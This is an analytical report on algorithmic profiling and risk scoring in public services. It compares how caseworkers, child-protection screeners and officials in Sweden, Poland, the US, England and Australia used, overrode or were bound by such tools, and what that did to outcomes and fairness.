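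The reasons that caseworkers recorded suggest that eligibility rules and refusals explain part of the result. These reasons exist only for departures from job search assistance, and Rambjer compares the employment rate of those left to search alone with the 55.6% she would expect from random placement. Where the caseworker wrote that the person was likely to find work anyway, the rate was 6.8 points higher, so these judgements were better than chance. But 448 people did not get job search assistance because they sat on the board of a company, and 295 because they already had help from an organisation that employers and unions fund for laid-off workers. Employment rates in these two groups were about 17 points below the benchmark, but the caseworkers were applying the service's eligibility guidelines and probably not making a prediction. Another 195 people had declined the help, and their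 rate was 32 points below the benchmark.

The study counts some rule-following and some respect for jobseekers' wishes as discretion. Rambjer acknowledges both possibilities. It is hard to say how much of the 1.3 points they explain, because caseworkers did not have to give reasons for most of their departures.

### Natives and immigrants

The tool recommended support for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Some difference is reasonable, since immigrants had weaker job prospects on average. Rambjer considers support fair if it is inversely proportional to a group's job prospects, so a group half as likely to find work should get twice as much support. By that standard, the tool still favoured immigrants by about 7 percentage points.

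Caseworkers reduced the gap in access to programmes by placing 12.7% of natives and 15.3% of immigrants in them. But natives who met a caseworker with a high override rate were less likely to be in work six months later, so more equal access did not help them find work, at least in the short run. Rambjer found no clear effect on immigrants.

Being left out of a programme can also protect a jobseeker, because those who refuse a placement can lose benefits. Caseworkers did not make access more equal for everyone. The tool recommended support for 9.7% of women and 8.4% of men, but caseworkers gave it to 12.3% of women and 14.3% of men.

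### How far the Swedish results apply

The tool that prevailed over the caseworkers was fairly weak. By the service's own figures, the model classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. A manual check found that 20–25% of case files mentioned a job or full-time studies missing from the registers used to train the model.

The service replaced the model in April 2023. The new one classifies 74.9% of outcomes correctly and shows caseworkers which factors mattered most for the prediction. Caseworkers may now override it in any direction without approval. Seeing why the tool made a recommendation may help them judge when to depart from it, or may make the recommendation more convincing. Rambjer's data end before the change, so they cannot show which effect occurred.

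The study also leaves out many of the people most relevant to this subject. Jobseekers aged 16 to 24 and those in the youth job guarantee made up 24% of the initial pool, but Rambjer excluded them because their cases did not follow the usual random allocation. She also excluded local offices, which see people who need a translator or have no electronic ID. Caseworkers might do better with these jobseekers because a conversation may reveal more about them than a form does, but the Swedish data can't be used to test this.

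Rambjer could follow people reliably for only twelve months, and some programmes take longer to show results. In Denmark, *What Works for the Unemployed?* used a similar random allocation and found that classroom training raised employment by 29% two years after people lost their jobs. That figure applies to jobseekers whose placement depended on which caseworker they met, the group for whom discretion matters. If Swedish training works in the same way, some overrides that look like mistakes after six months may turn out well.

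The main result also depends on extending a line beyond most of the data. When Rambjer instead assumed the best and worst possible outcomes for everyone she could not observe, the range was too wide to show whether the caseworkers or the tool did better. There is some evidence in the caseworkers' favour from Belgium. In *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) found that counsellors in Flanders appear to have valuable private information. The Swedish study is therefore a weaker reason to take discretion away than to doubt that it improves placements by default, though it does give good reason for that doubt.

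### Poland's formula and its hidden quotas

Poland used profiling from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Profile I was mainly for people who needed only job placement, and profile II gave access to most programmes. People in profile III had no right to any regular programme, and the alternatives the law offered them hardly existed. The ministry kept the formula secret until an administrative court ruled in 2016 that it was public information. In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) compared the formula with the law it was supposed to apply.

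The statute required help to be appropriate to a person's needs, and a ministerial regulation listed 15 factors to consider, such as commitment to looking for work. Neither assigned weights to the factors, so job centres had to judge their importance case by case. The formula replaced that judgement with 24 questions. The software already held the answers to eight. The caseworker asked the other 16 in an interview and picked each answer from a fixed list. Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points. The software added up the points under two headings, distance from the labour market and readiness to enter it, and compared the totals with fixed boundaries.

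The software differed a lot from the law it implemented. The regulation referred to a person's "reasons" for registering, but the questionnaire accepted only one main reason. In a question about what people would do to improve their chances, willingness to work without a contract counted as a good sign, although the labour code requires a written contract.

Neither parliament nor the public knew about the largest change. The ministry adjusted the formula until it put about 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. In 2015 it changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, which by its own estimate would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. Money was scarce, and in 2011 fewer than 13% of registered jobseekers got a place on any programme, although around 90% belonged to a group with legal priority. As with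 Daniel's cut-off, a person's category depended on how much help the state could pay for, but in Poland even the caseworker could not know that.

In Poland, policymakers themselves made the policy choices in the tool, whereas researchers often worry that programmers quietly make such choices when they turn law into code. Ministry officials and job centre staff chose the questions and initial points in discussions, and a statistician joined later to adjust the formula. They had a first version in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the statute.

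### Why Polish staff rarely changed a profile

Caseworkers had the final choice in every case and had to justify it only if they disagreed with the software. They changed fewer than 4% of profiles, but not necessarily because they trusted the tool. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that staff were critical of it but reluctant to override it, and that they had ways of working around it without openly correcting it. Some, for instance, entered answers that would produce the profile they wanted.

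The 4% override rate therefore understates how much staff influenced the results. When a caseworker changed an answer to get someone into profile II, the file wrongly shows that the jobseeker gave that answer and that the caseworker agreed with the computer. A manager who looked only at the override rate would conclude that the tool worked well.

Earlier research explained overreliance on such tools mainly by the limits of human attention and judgement. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that this explanation leaves out the setting in which staff work. She identifies four groups of factors that affect how well staff can oversee a tool: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Poland provides clear examples of three. The ministry wanted job centres to apply uniform criteria and had fixed the proportions in advance (policy). The offices were short of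 staff (organisation). The software hid the points, would not produce a profile until every question had an answer, and asked for a justification only when the caseworker disagreed (technology). Professionalism is harder to see from outside, but it plausibly includes whether a caseworker thinks of the placement as her own decision. If this is right, training alone will not improve oversight much.

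Sweden and Poland both required caseworkers to give a reason for at least some departures from the tool, yet Swedish caseworkers departed from most recommendations of job search assistance, while Polish caseworkers almost never changed a profile. Having to give a reason probably discourages some caseworkers, but it cannot by itself explain the Polish figure. Pressure from managers, workload and the ease of changing an answer instead of the profile are also plausible explanations.

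Profiling ended for a different reason. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018 because the rules on which personal data to use should have been in the statute, not the minister's regulation. A new government withdrew the system the following year. Parliament could have met the Tribunal's objection by moving the list of data into the statute, without changing the quotas or the 4%.

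### A Swiss tool that caseworkers ignored, and a Greek one still to come

Staff can also ignore a tool so often that a trial cannot show whether it works. Rambjer describes a randomised pilot in Switzerland, reported in 2006, in which researchers gave some caseworkers a statistical tool for choosing programmes. The caseworkers mostly did not follow it, and the researchers found no significant difference in employment between the groups.

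That result is weak evidence of the quality of the advice. Suppose following the tool would have raised a jobseeker's chance of work by 5 percentage points, and caseworkers followed it in one case out of ten. The average difference between the groups would be half a percentage point, which a pilot could easily miss. A service testing a tool needs to know how often staff followed it, or it may discard a good tool or keep a useless one.

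Greece's public employment service, DYPA, is developing a tool to identify vulnerable jobseekers and refer them to support. The OECD's *Strengthening Individualised Support for Jobseekers Furthest from the Labour Market in Greece* proposes how to monitor the tool, but there are no results yet. DYPA would track money, staff time, training, referrals and the wait for a first meeting, and later how long people stay unemployed. It would also survey counsellors, log how they use the tool and let them send feedback from within it. The OECD recommends a randomised trial comparing the new tool with the existing one, where feasible.

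The Swedish and Swiss experience suggests that DYPA's usage logs should record the tool's recommendation and the counsellor's decision as separate entries, along with whether the person started the programme. Researchers would then not have to guess, as Rambjer did, whether an empty place on a course meant that the counsellor had overridden the tool.

However, better identification may not lead to more help. Only about 4% of Greek jobseekers take part in employment programmes, and the OECD suggests using this as a benchmark. If the number of places stays the same, a counsellor who agrees with the tool's assessment that someone needs intensive support may still have nothing to offer.

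### What it costs to disagree

| System | What caseworkers could change | What it cost them | How often they departed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2022 | Any placement, but entry to job search assistance only with approval | A committee's approval to move someone into job search assistance, a recorded reason to move someone out, otherwise nothing | 13.5%, counting only the choice between support and none |
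| Sweden, since April 2023 | Any placement | No outside approval | Outside Rambjer's data |
| Poland, 2014–2019 | Any profile | A justification | Under 4% |

A service that wants caseworkers to use their discretion should consider separately how hard it is to override the tool in each direction, because mistakes in different directions do different harm. In Poland, moving someone out of profile III was as hard for a caseworker as moving someone into it. Yet a person wrongly placed in profile III lost access to every regular programme, while a person wrongly placed in profile II mainly took up a place and had to meet more obligations. The ministry could have let caseworkers move people out of profile III freely and required a colleague's agreement before moving anyone in. More people would then have ended up in profile II than the quota allowed, and the ministry would have had to pay for more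 places or explain openly why it would not.

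## How do child protection and youth services use scores and assessments?

Child protection agencies use the term screening for deciding whether to investigate a report about a child. This choice is more serious than assigning a jobseeker to a category, where a mistake may mean a missed training course. A wrong screening decision may leave a child in danger or lead an investigator to question a family that has done nothing harmful. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, make more than 80 of these decisions a day and have had a score to help them since August 2016.

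### How the Allegheny tool works

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the likelihood that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of a report. It covers reports that state law lets the county either investigate or dismiss. Such reports made up 79% of all reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

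The tool enters a case in five steps, which Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes:

1. A call screener records the allegation, checks the details with the person who reported it and adds anyone missing from the household.
2. She matches the names against the county's data warehouse and runs the tool, which gives the report a single score from 1 to 20.
3. Her screen shows either the score or a label that sets a default decision.
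4. She and her supervisor decide whether to investigate, and the supervisor can override the default.
5. If they decide to investigate, the investigator visits the family without ever seeing the score.

The default depends on the children's ages as well as the score. These are the rules the county published in April 2024.

| Score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
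| 18–20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" instead of the score | Investigate |
| 1–12 | All aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol" | Do not investigate |
| Any other combination | | The score | None |

The county says that supervisors regularly override the defaults. Overrides of the low-risk default are especially important, because if a supervisor wrongly accepts "low-risk protocol", nobody visits, and the mistake comes to light only if someone reports the family again or the child gets hurt. After a wrongly accepted "high-risk protocol", an investigator visits and can close the case. The age limit reduces the danger of missed cases, since a low score never triggers the low-risk default when a child under 7 lives in the home.

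The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. But harm is different from removal, and a model trained on removals partly predicts danger and partly predicts how the agency and courts tend to act. The data will show a child who stayed safely at home if nobody discovers that a parent is hitting them, and a serious case if officials mistake poverty for neglect and remove the child. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county dropped that measure because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

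### What staff did when the score was wrong

Soon after the launch, some scores were calculated from wrong data because database queries returned zeros where a family had a history. The family could then look safer than its records suggested. It would have been unethical to create such errors for an experiment, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the accident to see whether staff would notice. They analysed 11,802 referrals, excluding those the county had to investigate by law, and compared the score staff saw with the score the tool should have shown.

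The rules were slightly different then. A removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report. Staff still investigated only 66% of flagged referrals. They investigated 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they evidently noticed something in some of these cases, but that was still higher than the rate of about 45% for referrals overall.

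Staff did better when the score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings supported these choices. They opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, and for 15% of the other investigated families in the same band.

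Below the highest band, however, staff showed no comparable ability to spot scores that were too high. They seem to have been better at catching danger the tool had missed than at recognising false alarms. That may be safer for children, but it means human review gave families less protection from unnecessary investigations.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results partly to the information staff could see. Screeners had heard the call and could open the original records, which still showed the missing history. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. A screener who has only ever worked with a score might be less likely to check the information behind it, and the study cannot rule that out.

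The tool mostly changed which families staff investigated, rather than how many. Before the launch, staff investigated 58% of the referrals that the tool would have flagged, and afterwards 71%. The share of all referrals they investigated stayed the same.

Staff also had doubts about the tool. In a survey reported in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), 72% of call screeners said that a score occasionally seemed inaccurate, and only half were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. According to the department's summary of later interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or did not want the extra work of disagreeing. Nobody had told them how it weighted the data, so some reran it with slightly different entries. They did this only to understand the score,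 unlike the Polish caseworkers who changed answers to get a particular profile.

### Racial disparity with and without staff

Research on the Allegheny tool supports both the claim that it reduces racial disparity and the claim that it is racially biased. Both can be true because they are based on different comparisons.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the investigation rate for Black children is 10 percentage points higher than for white children when staff work without the tool, 5 points higher when staff use it, and 15 points higher if the tool decides alone. Giving staff the tool would then halve the gap, but letting it decide alone would make the gap wider than it was without the tool.

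Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool's launch, using referrals it did not affect to account for other changes over the same period. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that, in their results, the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an earlier period with a simpler comparison and found only slight changes.

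In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the tool's decisions would have been racially biased, and staff reduced the bias by overriding mistakes. Overrides may therefore have produced part of the improvement since the launch, so the county can't use that improvement as a reason to restrict overrides.

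A smaller gap also does not show that the agency investigates the right families. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) covers a later version of the tool. Staff became much more likely to investigate families under the high-risk protocol, but the additional investigations did not lead to more help. The share of investigated children whose families the agency then accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. Some of that fall probably came from other policy changes, since the share also fell for reports that the tool did not cover.

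### A randomised trial in Colorado

Studies of the Allegheny tool mostly judge it by what the agency did next. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used hospital records from across Colorado to measure what happened to the children in a Larimer County trial. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. One worker read out the allegation, others looked up the family's history, and the team discussed the report until everyone agreed whether to investigate. The researchers randomly assigned households to two groups. For one group, the team could also open a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the chance of foster care placement within two years. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of placement, and a score of 15 meant a 14% chance. The tool did not set a default or recommend a decision,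 and the team could ignore the score. According to discussion notes, teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills built one index of harm from six kinds of hospital visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergency visits. Children whose team had the tool scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on the index. Children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 higher than those who did not, a difference about nine times as large. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from roughly 17 per 100 children to 13.

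The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The main result is only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.046). The researchers had named the six kinds of visit in advance but not the method of combining them, and none of the six changed significantly on its own. All six fell, though, and most other ways of combining them gave similar results. There was no clear effect on how often people reported the children again.

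Surprisingly, the gain came from teams choosing different families to investigate at every level of the score. Teams with the tool investigated roughly 30% of families, about the same share as teams without it, and did not investigate high-scoring families any more often. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited when the team had used the tool, compared with 6% when it had not. Children left alone by teams with the tool also came to less harm later than those left alone by teams without it.

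The trial provides weaker evidence about race than earlier reports of it suggested, partly because it included only 170 Black children. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate if the child was Black, and with the tool the difference largely disappeared. But some groups in that comparison had as few as 23 children. In its 2024 summary, the county credits the trial with a 56% cut in the racial gap in injury admissions, citing a 2022 draft. In the current version, the reductions in harm gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income are large but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Grimon and Mills explain that a coding error had made an earlier joint test look highly significant.

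### Would the tool have done better alone?

The law did not allow a trial in which software decided by itself, so Grimon and Mills estimated the result from the families whose teams had no score. They assumed that the tool would have picked the 30% with the highest scores for investigation. Where the team had made the same choice, Grimon and Mills knew the outcome. Where the team had investigated and the tool would not have, they assumed that the child would have been as well off without a visit, which favours the tool.

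That left the children whom the team had passed over and the tool would have picked. For each of them, the estimated harm was

max(y − R, H)

where y is the harm the child actually came to, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and H is the lowest possible value, a child with no relevant hospital visits. For any realistic R, teams with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was too small to be statistically clear. Given that the assumptions favoured the tool, this is a respectable result for the teams. The tool alone would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without it.

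Another of their comparisons is directly relevant to Allegheny's high-risk default. It looks at children who scored 20 but were not investigated. When teams had no access to the score, these children later came to more harm than average by almost 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 when teams could see it. Making investigation the default at 20 might have protected children whose teams were working without the tool, but teams that could see the score had already found most of those in danger. The number of children at a single score is small, so this result is a reason to test such a default but doesn't prove that it is useless.

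### Why people and the tool worked well together

The Colorado result is compatible with the Swedish one, where jobseekers did slightly worse when caseworkers departed from the tool, because the two studies made different comparisons. Rambjer compared caseworkers against the tool, while the Colorado trial compared staff who had a tool with staff who did not. A tool can improve people's decisions even if some of their overrides are mistakes. In Sweden, no group of caseworkers worked without the tool, so nobody knows whether it helped them.

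The work also differed. The Colorado score did not take the new allegation into account, because the county did not upload the text of calls to the servers that calculated it. Staff knew this, and their training used examples in which the score should not decide the outcome. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would score low, yet the law required an investigation. Another child might score high because of old cases, even though the new report described nothing that counted as abuse. Staff therefore had a good idea of when they had information the tool lacked, while a Swedish caseworker who saw only a category had to guess what information it already reflected.

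The score also summarised a family's history in seconds, which may have left teams more time for the current allegation. Teams with the tool were more likely to write about siblings and custody, and about what was new or urgent, by about 4 percentage points each. The benefit was almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills also think that staff considered whether another visit would help, as well as how much danger a child was in. Investigators had already visited many of the highest-scoring families in the past year. The Swedish tool did not account for this difference between need and benefit, but staff here may have judged it well.

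Working in a group probably helped too, because a worker who has to persuade four colleagues cannot accept a score without comment. Larger teams had somewhat fairer results on some measures, but the researchers did not assign team sizes at random or compare teams with individual decision-makers. An agency that gives the same tool to one screener with a queue of calls should not expect the same gain.

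### New York's six algorithms

New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used a predictive score since 2018 and now has six algorithms, according to the news site Defector. The first scores families on 279 variables. Its designers trained it on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child came to severe harm. Severe harm is closer to what the agency wants to prevent than removal from the family is. The agency says the algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for employees to review and do not make final decisions.

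As with DWP's selection of benefit claims, that assurance does not cover the choice of whom to review. But the agency does need some way to choose, because it receives more than 65,000 hotline calls a year and cannot give every case the same attention. A family may even benefit from a review if it leads to better supervision of an overstretched caseworker, and not just to more visits and questions.

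Much of the criticism concerns the variables used in the score, which include the mother's age, the neighbourhood and whether a parent suffered abuse as a child. A parent can't easily change any of these. Earlier contact with the agency also counts, even if the agency found no abuse or neglect, so a groundless report can raise a family's score. Richard Wexler of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform calls such scores self-fulfilling prophecies, since a family that was poor when officials first mistook poverty for neglect will often still be poor a year later.

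The agency's own audit found substantial variation between racial and ethnic groups, which it attributed partly to real differences and partly to bias. In 2024, 82% of the agency's investigations concerned Black or Latino families, who make up 48% of the city's population. That gap predates the algorithms, so it is not evidence that they caused it. But the agency's annual disclosures do not explain in detail how caseworkers use the scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the algorithms narrow or widen the gap.

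### New federal money for predictive tools

More American agencies may soon face these questions. In May 2026 the federal government announced $6 million for predictive tools in child welfare. The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) describes ten planned awards of $400,000 to $600,000 to state, territorial or tribal agencies, for three-year projects starting on 30 September 2026. The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over two years, so one of these grants could pay for a similar tool and some of the testing.

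Under the notice, agencies may use the money for hotline screening, and also to flag high-risk cases during investigations, balance staff workloads or match children with foster families. Flagging cases during an investigation would remove a protection kept in Allegheny and Colorado, where investigators assess the home without a score to influence them.

Applicants must explain how they will set risk thresholds and check that these suit their area, "including opportunities for clinical overrides". They must also monitor and recalibrate the model. The notice bars spending on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including related research, so an agency would need to find out early whether it may use the grant to compare investigation rates by race. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a campaigning newsletter, criticises the programme and points to false alarms from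 earlier tools in Illinois and Los Angeles.

### Forms that leave the conclusion to the practitioner

Services can also structure a decision without calculating a score. In structured professional judgement, a form lists what the practitioner should find out and consider. She then reaches her own conclusion and gives reasons for it.

Since April 2024, youth justice services in England and Wales have had to use the Prevention and Diversion Assessment Tool when they deal with a child's offence outside court. The tool is optional for preventive work with children who may be drawn into offending. The form has ten sections. The early ones cover the child's circumstances, including family, education, friends and experiences of exploitation, and what lies behind the behaviour. The practitioner then records any decision and the reasons for it, agrees a plan with the child, and writes their own analysis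 and recommended support. The last sections cover what to do if things change, how the support will end, and any confidential information.

The Youth Justice Board's *Assessment in context* (2026) draws on interviews with 39 practitioners, 13 managers and 10 children in five services. Some practitioners said that the assessment form had changed how they thought about a child. One said of work on court orders, "I tend not to use the word 'risk' anymore". This practitioner now wrote about behaviour and other people's safety instead. Children were more willing to talk when the first meeting felt informal, and they engaged more when they could see their own needs in the plan. A form with space for a child's answer makes it easier to ask what would help than a score calculated before anyone has met the child.

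But filling in a form can take up time that practitioners need for judgement. Practitioners found this one long and repetitive, especially for children with few needs. Some case systems were slow to save and lost work, and some locked an assessment once staff had submitted it. Staff responded by holding assessments back until just before the deadline, so colleagues could not see the latest assessment in the meantime. Training was also uneven. The Youth Justice Board assumed that people already knew how to assess a child and concentrated on principles, while some practitioners wanted someone to take them through the form. Practitioners had the power to reach a conclusion, but they lacked some of the time and preparation that professional authority requires.

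The interviews show how people experienced the form, but they cannot show whether two practitioners would reach the same conclusion about the same child, or whether children did better because of the form. The first gap is important because consistency was one of the reasons for introducing a national form.

Supporters of scores argue that software predicts better than forms do. Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a California comparison between software and a form that staff complete to classify a family's risk. Of the 7% of children whom the software rated as highest risk, 74.9% later went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group picked out by the form. One of the researchers also helped design the Allegheny tool, and foster care is again the agency's own decision, but the difference is large. Better prediction matters most when staff must choose quickly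 among hundreds of families they have never met, and less in youth justice, where the practitioner is sitting with the child and has to work out what support would help. A service could reasonably use a score for the first task and structured judgement for the second, as long as staff do not simply enter the score on the form as their conclusion.

### When the flag is an offer of help

Youth services could use similar methods to find teenagers at risk of becoming NEET (not in education, employment or training). Suppose a council's software flags Maya, a 15-year-old, because she has missed a lot of school. Who receives the flag matters a great deal. A youth worker could ring her and offer a mentor. A teacher might help her too, or might start to expect less of her.

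If Maya can refuse without consequences, a false alarm means little more than an awkward phone call for her, and the council can set a low threshold for flags. But if the youth worker records that she "failed to engage" and next year's model uses that as a risk factor, refusing will raise her score. If the same organisation later handles her benefits, she may not feel free to refuse at all. The council should tell her why it contacted her, let her correct the attendance record, and delete the flag if she turns the offer down. It should also let teenagers ask for a mentor themselves, since a girl who attends every day but has no idea what to do after she leaves school may never be flagged.

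## What happens when software or a contractor takes over a discretion?

Caseworkers in Sweden and Poland could at least depart from the tool's output. In April 2022 Australia's parliament gave officials new discretion over whether to cancel a jobseeker's income support, but until July 2024 the software kept cancelling payments as if the law had not changed. Two reports by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, trace this discretion from the statute to the software. They also cover the contractors whose decisions led up to each cancellation.

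### From "must" to "may"

Australians on income support must usually meet conditions such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018 the government has enforced these conditions through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system of escalating penalties that relies heavily on software. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, Services Australia pays and cancels the benefits, and contracted employment providers deal with most jobseekers day to day.

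A jobseeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits, the provider interviews her to check whether she can do what her plan requires. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment, and if it finds her capable, she enters the "Penalty Zone". Her first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs her one week's payment, and the second costs two. After the third, she loses the payment altogether and has to wait four weeks and apply again.

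Under the old law, an official who found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse had to impose the penalty. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that the 2022 amendment replaced "must" with "may". The official now also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response for this person. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

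Nobody built that new question into the process. If an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, the software cancelled the payment at once. Officials did not consider the question either, so the software was not stopping staff who wanted to be lenient. But an official who wanted to be lenient would apparently have had to record an excuse she did not believe, much as some Polish caseworkers entered false answers to get the profile they wanted.

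The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law. His opinion is not a court judgment, but DEWR's own legal advice had raised the same concern. In the *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), the department accepted all his recommendations.

DEWR could have pointed out that Australian social security law lets its secretary use computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. But a program that cancels every time exercises no discretion, and using it would be hard to reconcile with the rule against fettering discretion. Whether more flexible software could lawfully exercise a discretion is less clear, because Australian courts have not settled whether a person must always exercise it. The Ombudsman's guidance tells agencies to get independent legal advice before they automate a discretion.

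The unlawful decisions affected 964 people. (The figure of 9,642, which also circulates, seems to come from a footnote number printed directly after 964 in the report.) The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 cancellations, since some people lost their payment more than once. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but an average of 16% of people using the contracted services. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy, which an official might have considered if asked to decide.

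### Why nobody changed the software

DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendment was supposed to "better reflect existing practice", so it planned no new procedures. The policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording would do. Parliament then passed a broad discretion, and officials had to follow the enacted wording, whatever DEWR had intended.

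Services Australia came closest to preventing the mistake. In April 2021, a year before the change took effect, its staff asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting on this and other points was "critically important". DEWR replied that existing processes would stay the same, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. It later could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had decided that the change would not affect its work.

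Quality checks did not find the problem either. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but could not satisfy the Ombudsman that it also tested the software against the law. Testing against business rules shows whether software does what the department intends, but here the department's intention was mistaken. Services Australia did check whether decisions had legal support, but its staff also believed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. To find the error, someone had to start again from the wording of the statute, but no one's job included this.

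### Ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July and received the final advice in September.

Waiting for finished advice can be reasonable, since suspending a penalty means setting aside something Parliament authorised. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have acted on the first warning, but he thought it knew enough by March and had passed the risk to jobseekers by carrying on. Pausing also risked less harm, which supports his view. A four-month pause would have delayed some penalties if the draft had turned out to be wrong, whereas carrying on when it was right meant that people already below the poverty line lost four weeks' income. In the end, DEWR did not wait for the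 final advice.

DEWR made no public announcement in July. *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024), a letter to the minister from the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), records that DEWR briefed ACOSS on 27 November, nearly five months later. DEWR briefed the Ombudsman's office the same day. In February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters warning people they could lose their payment after their next failure.

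### What a proper decision would have changed

DEWR chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964. By the department's own test, lawful decisions would have let about two-thirds of them keep their payment. That share is large, although reviewers may be more generous when repaying someone than when deciding on a penalty.

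For 603 people, the reviewers found what they needed in DEWR's existing records. Officials might therefore have reached the same result at the time if they had been able to see those records and stopped to consider them.

DEWR asked the other 361 for more information. Only 54 replied, and 37 of them were recommended for compensation. A second search of the records added 11 people. Those with strong cases were probably more likely to reply, but some of the 300 or so who did not may well have qualified too. The Ombudsman called the approach unfair because it made jobseekers find evidence from up to three years earlier to correct the agencies' mistake. The 604 people whom DEWR had paid by December received an average of about A$1,445. Anyone who had also lost money through borrowing or late fees had to make a separate claim, and nobody had done so.

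### What contracted providers decide

All 964 people had a contracted provider when they lost their payment. Providers cannot cancel a payment, but DEWR's secretary has delegated many of the earlier decisions to them. They write the job plan, decide whether someone had a valid reason for missing a task, record demerits and suspend payments. They are also supposed to help the same person find work. In 2023–24, providers suspended payments 1,373,295 times, affecting 734,220 people.

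Services Australia checks some of these decisions later. Between April 2022 and July 2024, it investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27% after talking to the jobseeker. Medical conditions accounted for 21% of the rejections, and confusion about the requirement, such as turning up on the wrong day, accounted for another 21%. In a separate check between July and September 2024, it assessed 3,820 people and found that 51% could not meet the demands of their job plans.

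Neither figure is a simple error rate for providers. Services Australia told the Ombudsman that its capability assessments do not overturn providers' decisions. In 60% of the cases where it found someone not capable, the main reason was newly disclosed information, which the provider could not have considered. But the Ombudsman's staff watched officials conduct these interviews and found that the providers' notes were often minimal and generic. The outcome depended heavily on how well jobseekers could explain their circumstances to a stranger, and those who struggle to do so may be among the people with the most to disclose.

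Another check does point to mistakes by providers. In early 2024 DEWR reviewed interviews in which providers were supposed to reduce a person's requirements after finding that she could not meet them. In 54% of these interviews, providers had not followed the correct procedure.

Late checking also hurts people who turn out to have done nothing wrong. In the Penalty Zone, software suspends a payment as soon as a provider reports a failure, whereas other jobseekers get five working days to respond. The 27% whose failures Services Australia rejected had therefore gone without money while they waited. The Ombudsman recommended giving everyone the five days. Services Australia did not accept this, because it considered it a matter for DEWR. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the report's recommendations "as they pertain to the department".

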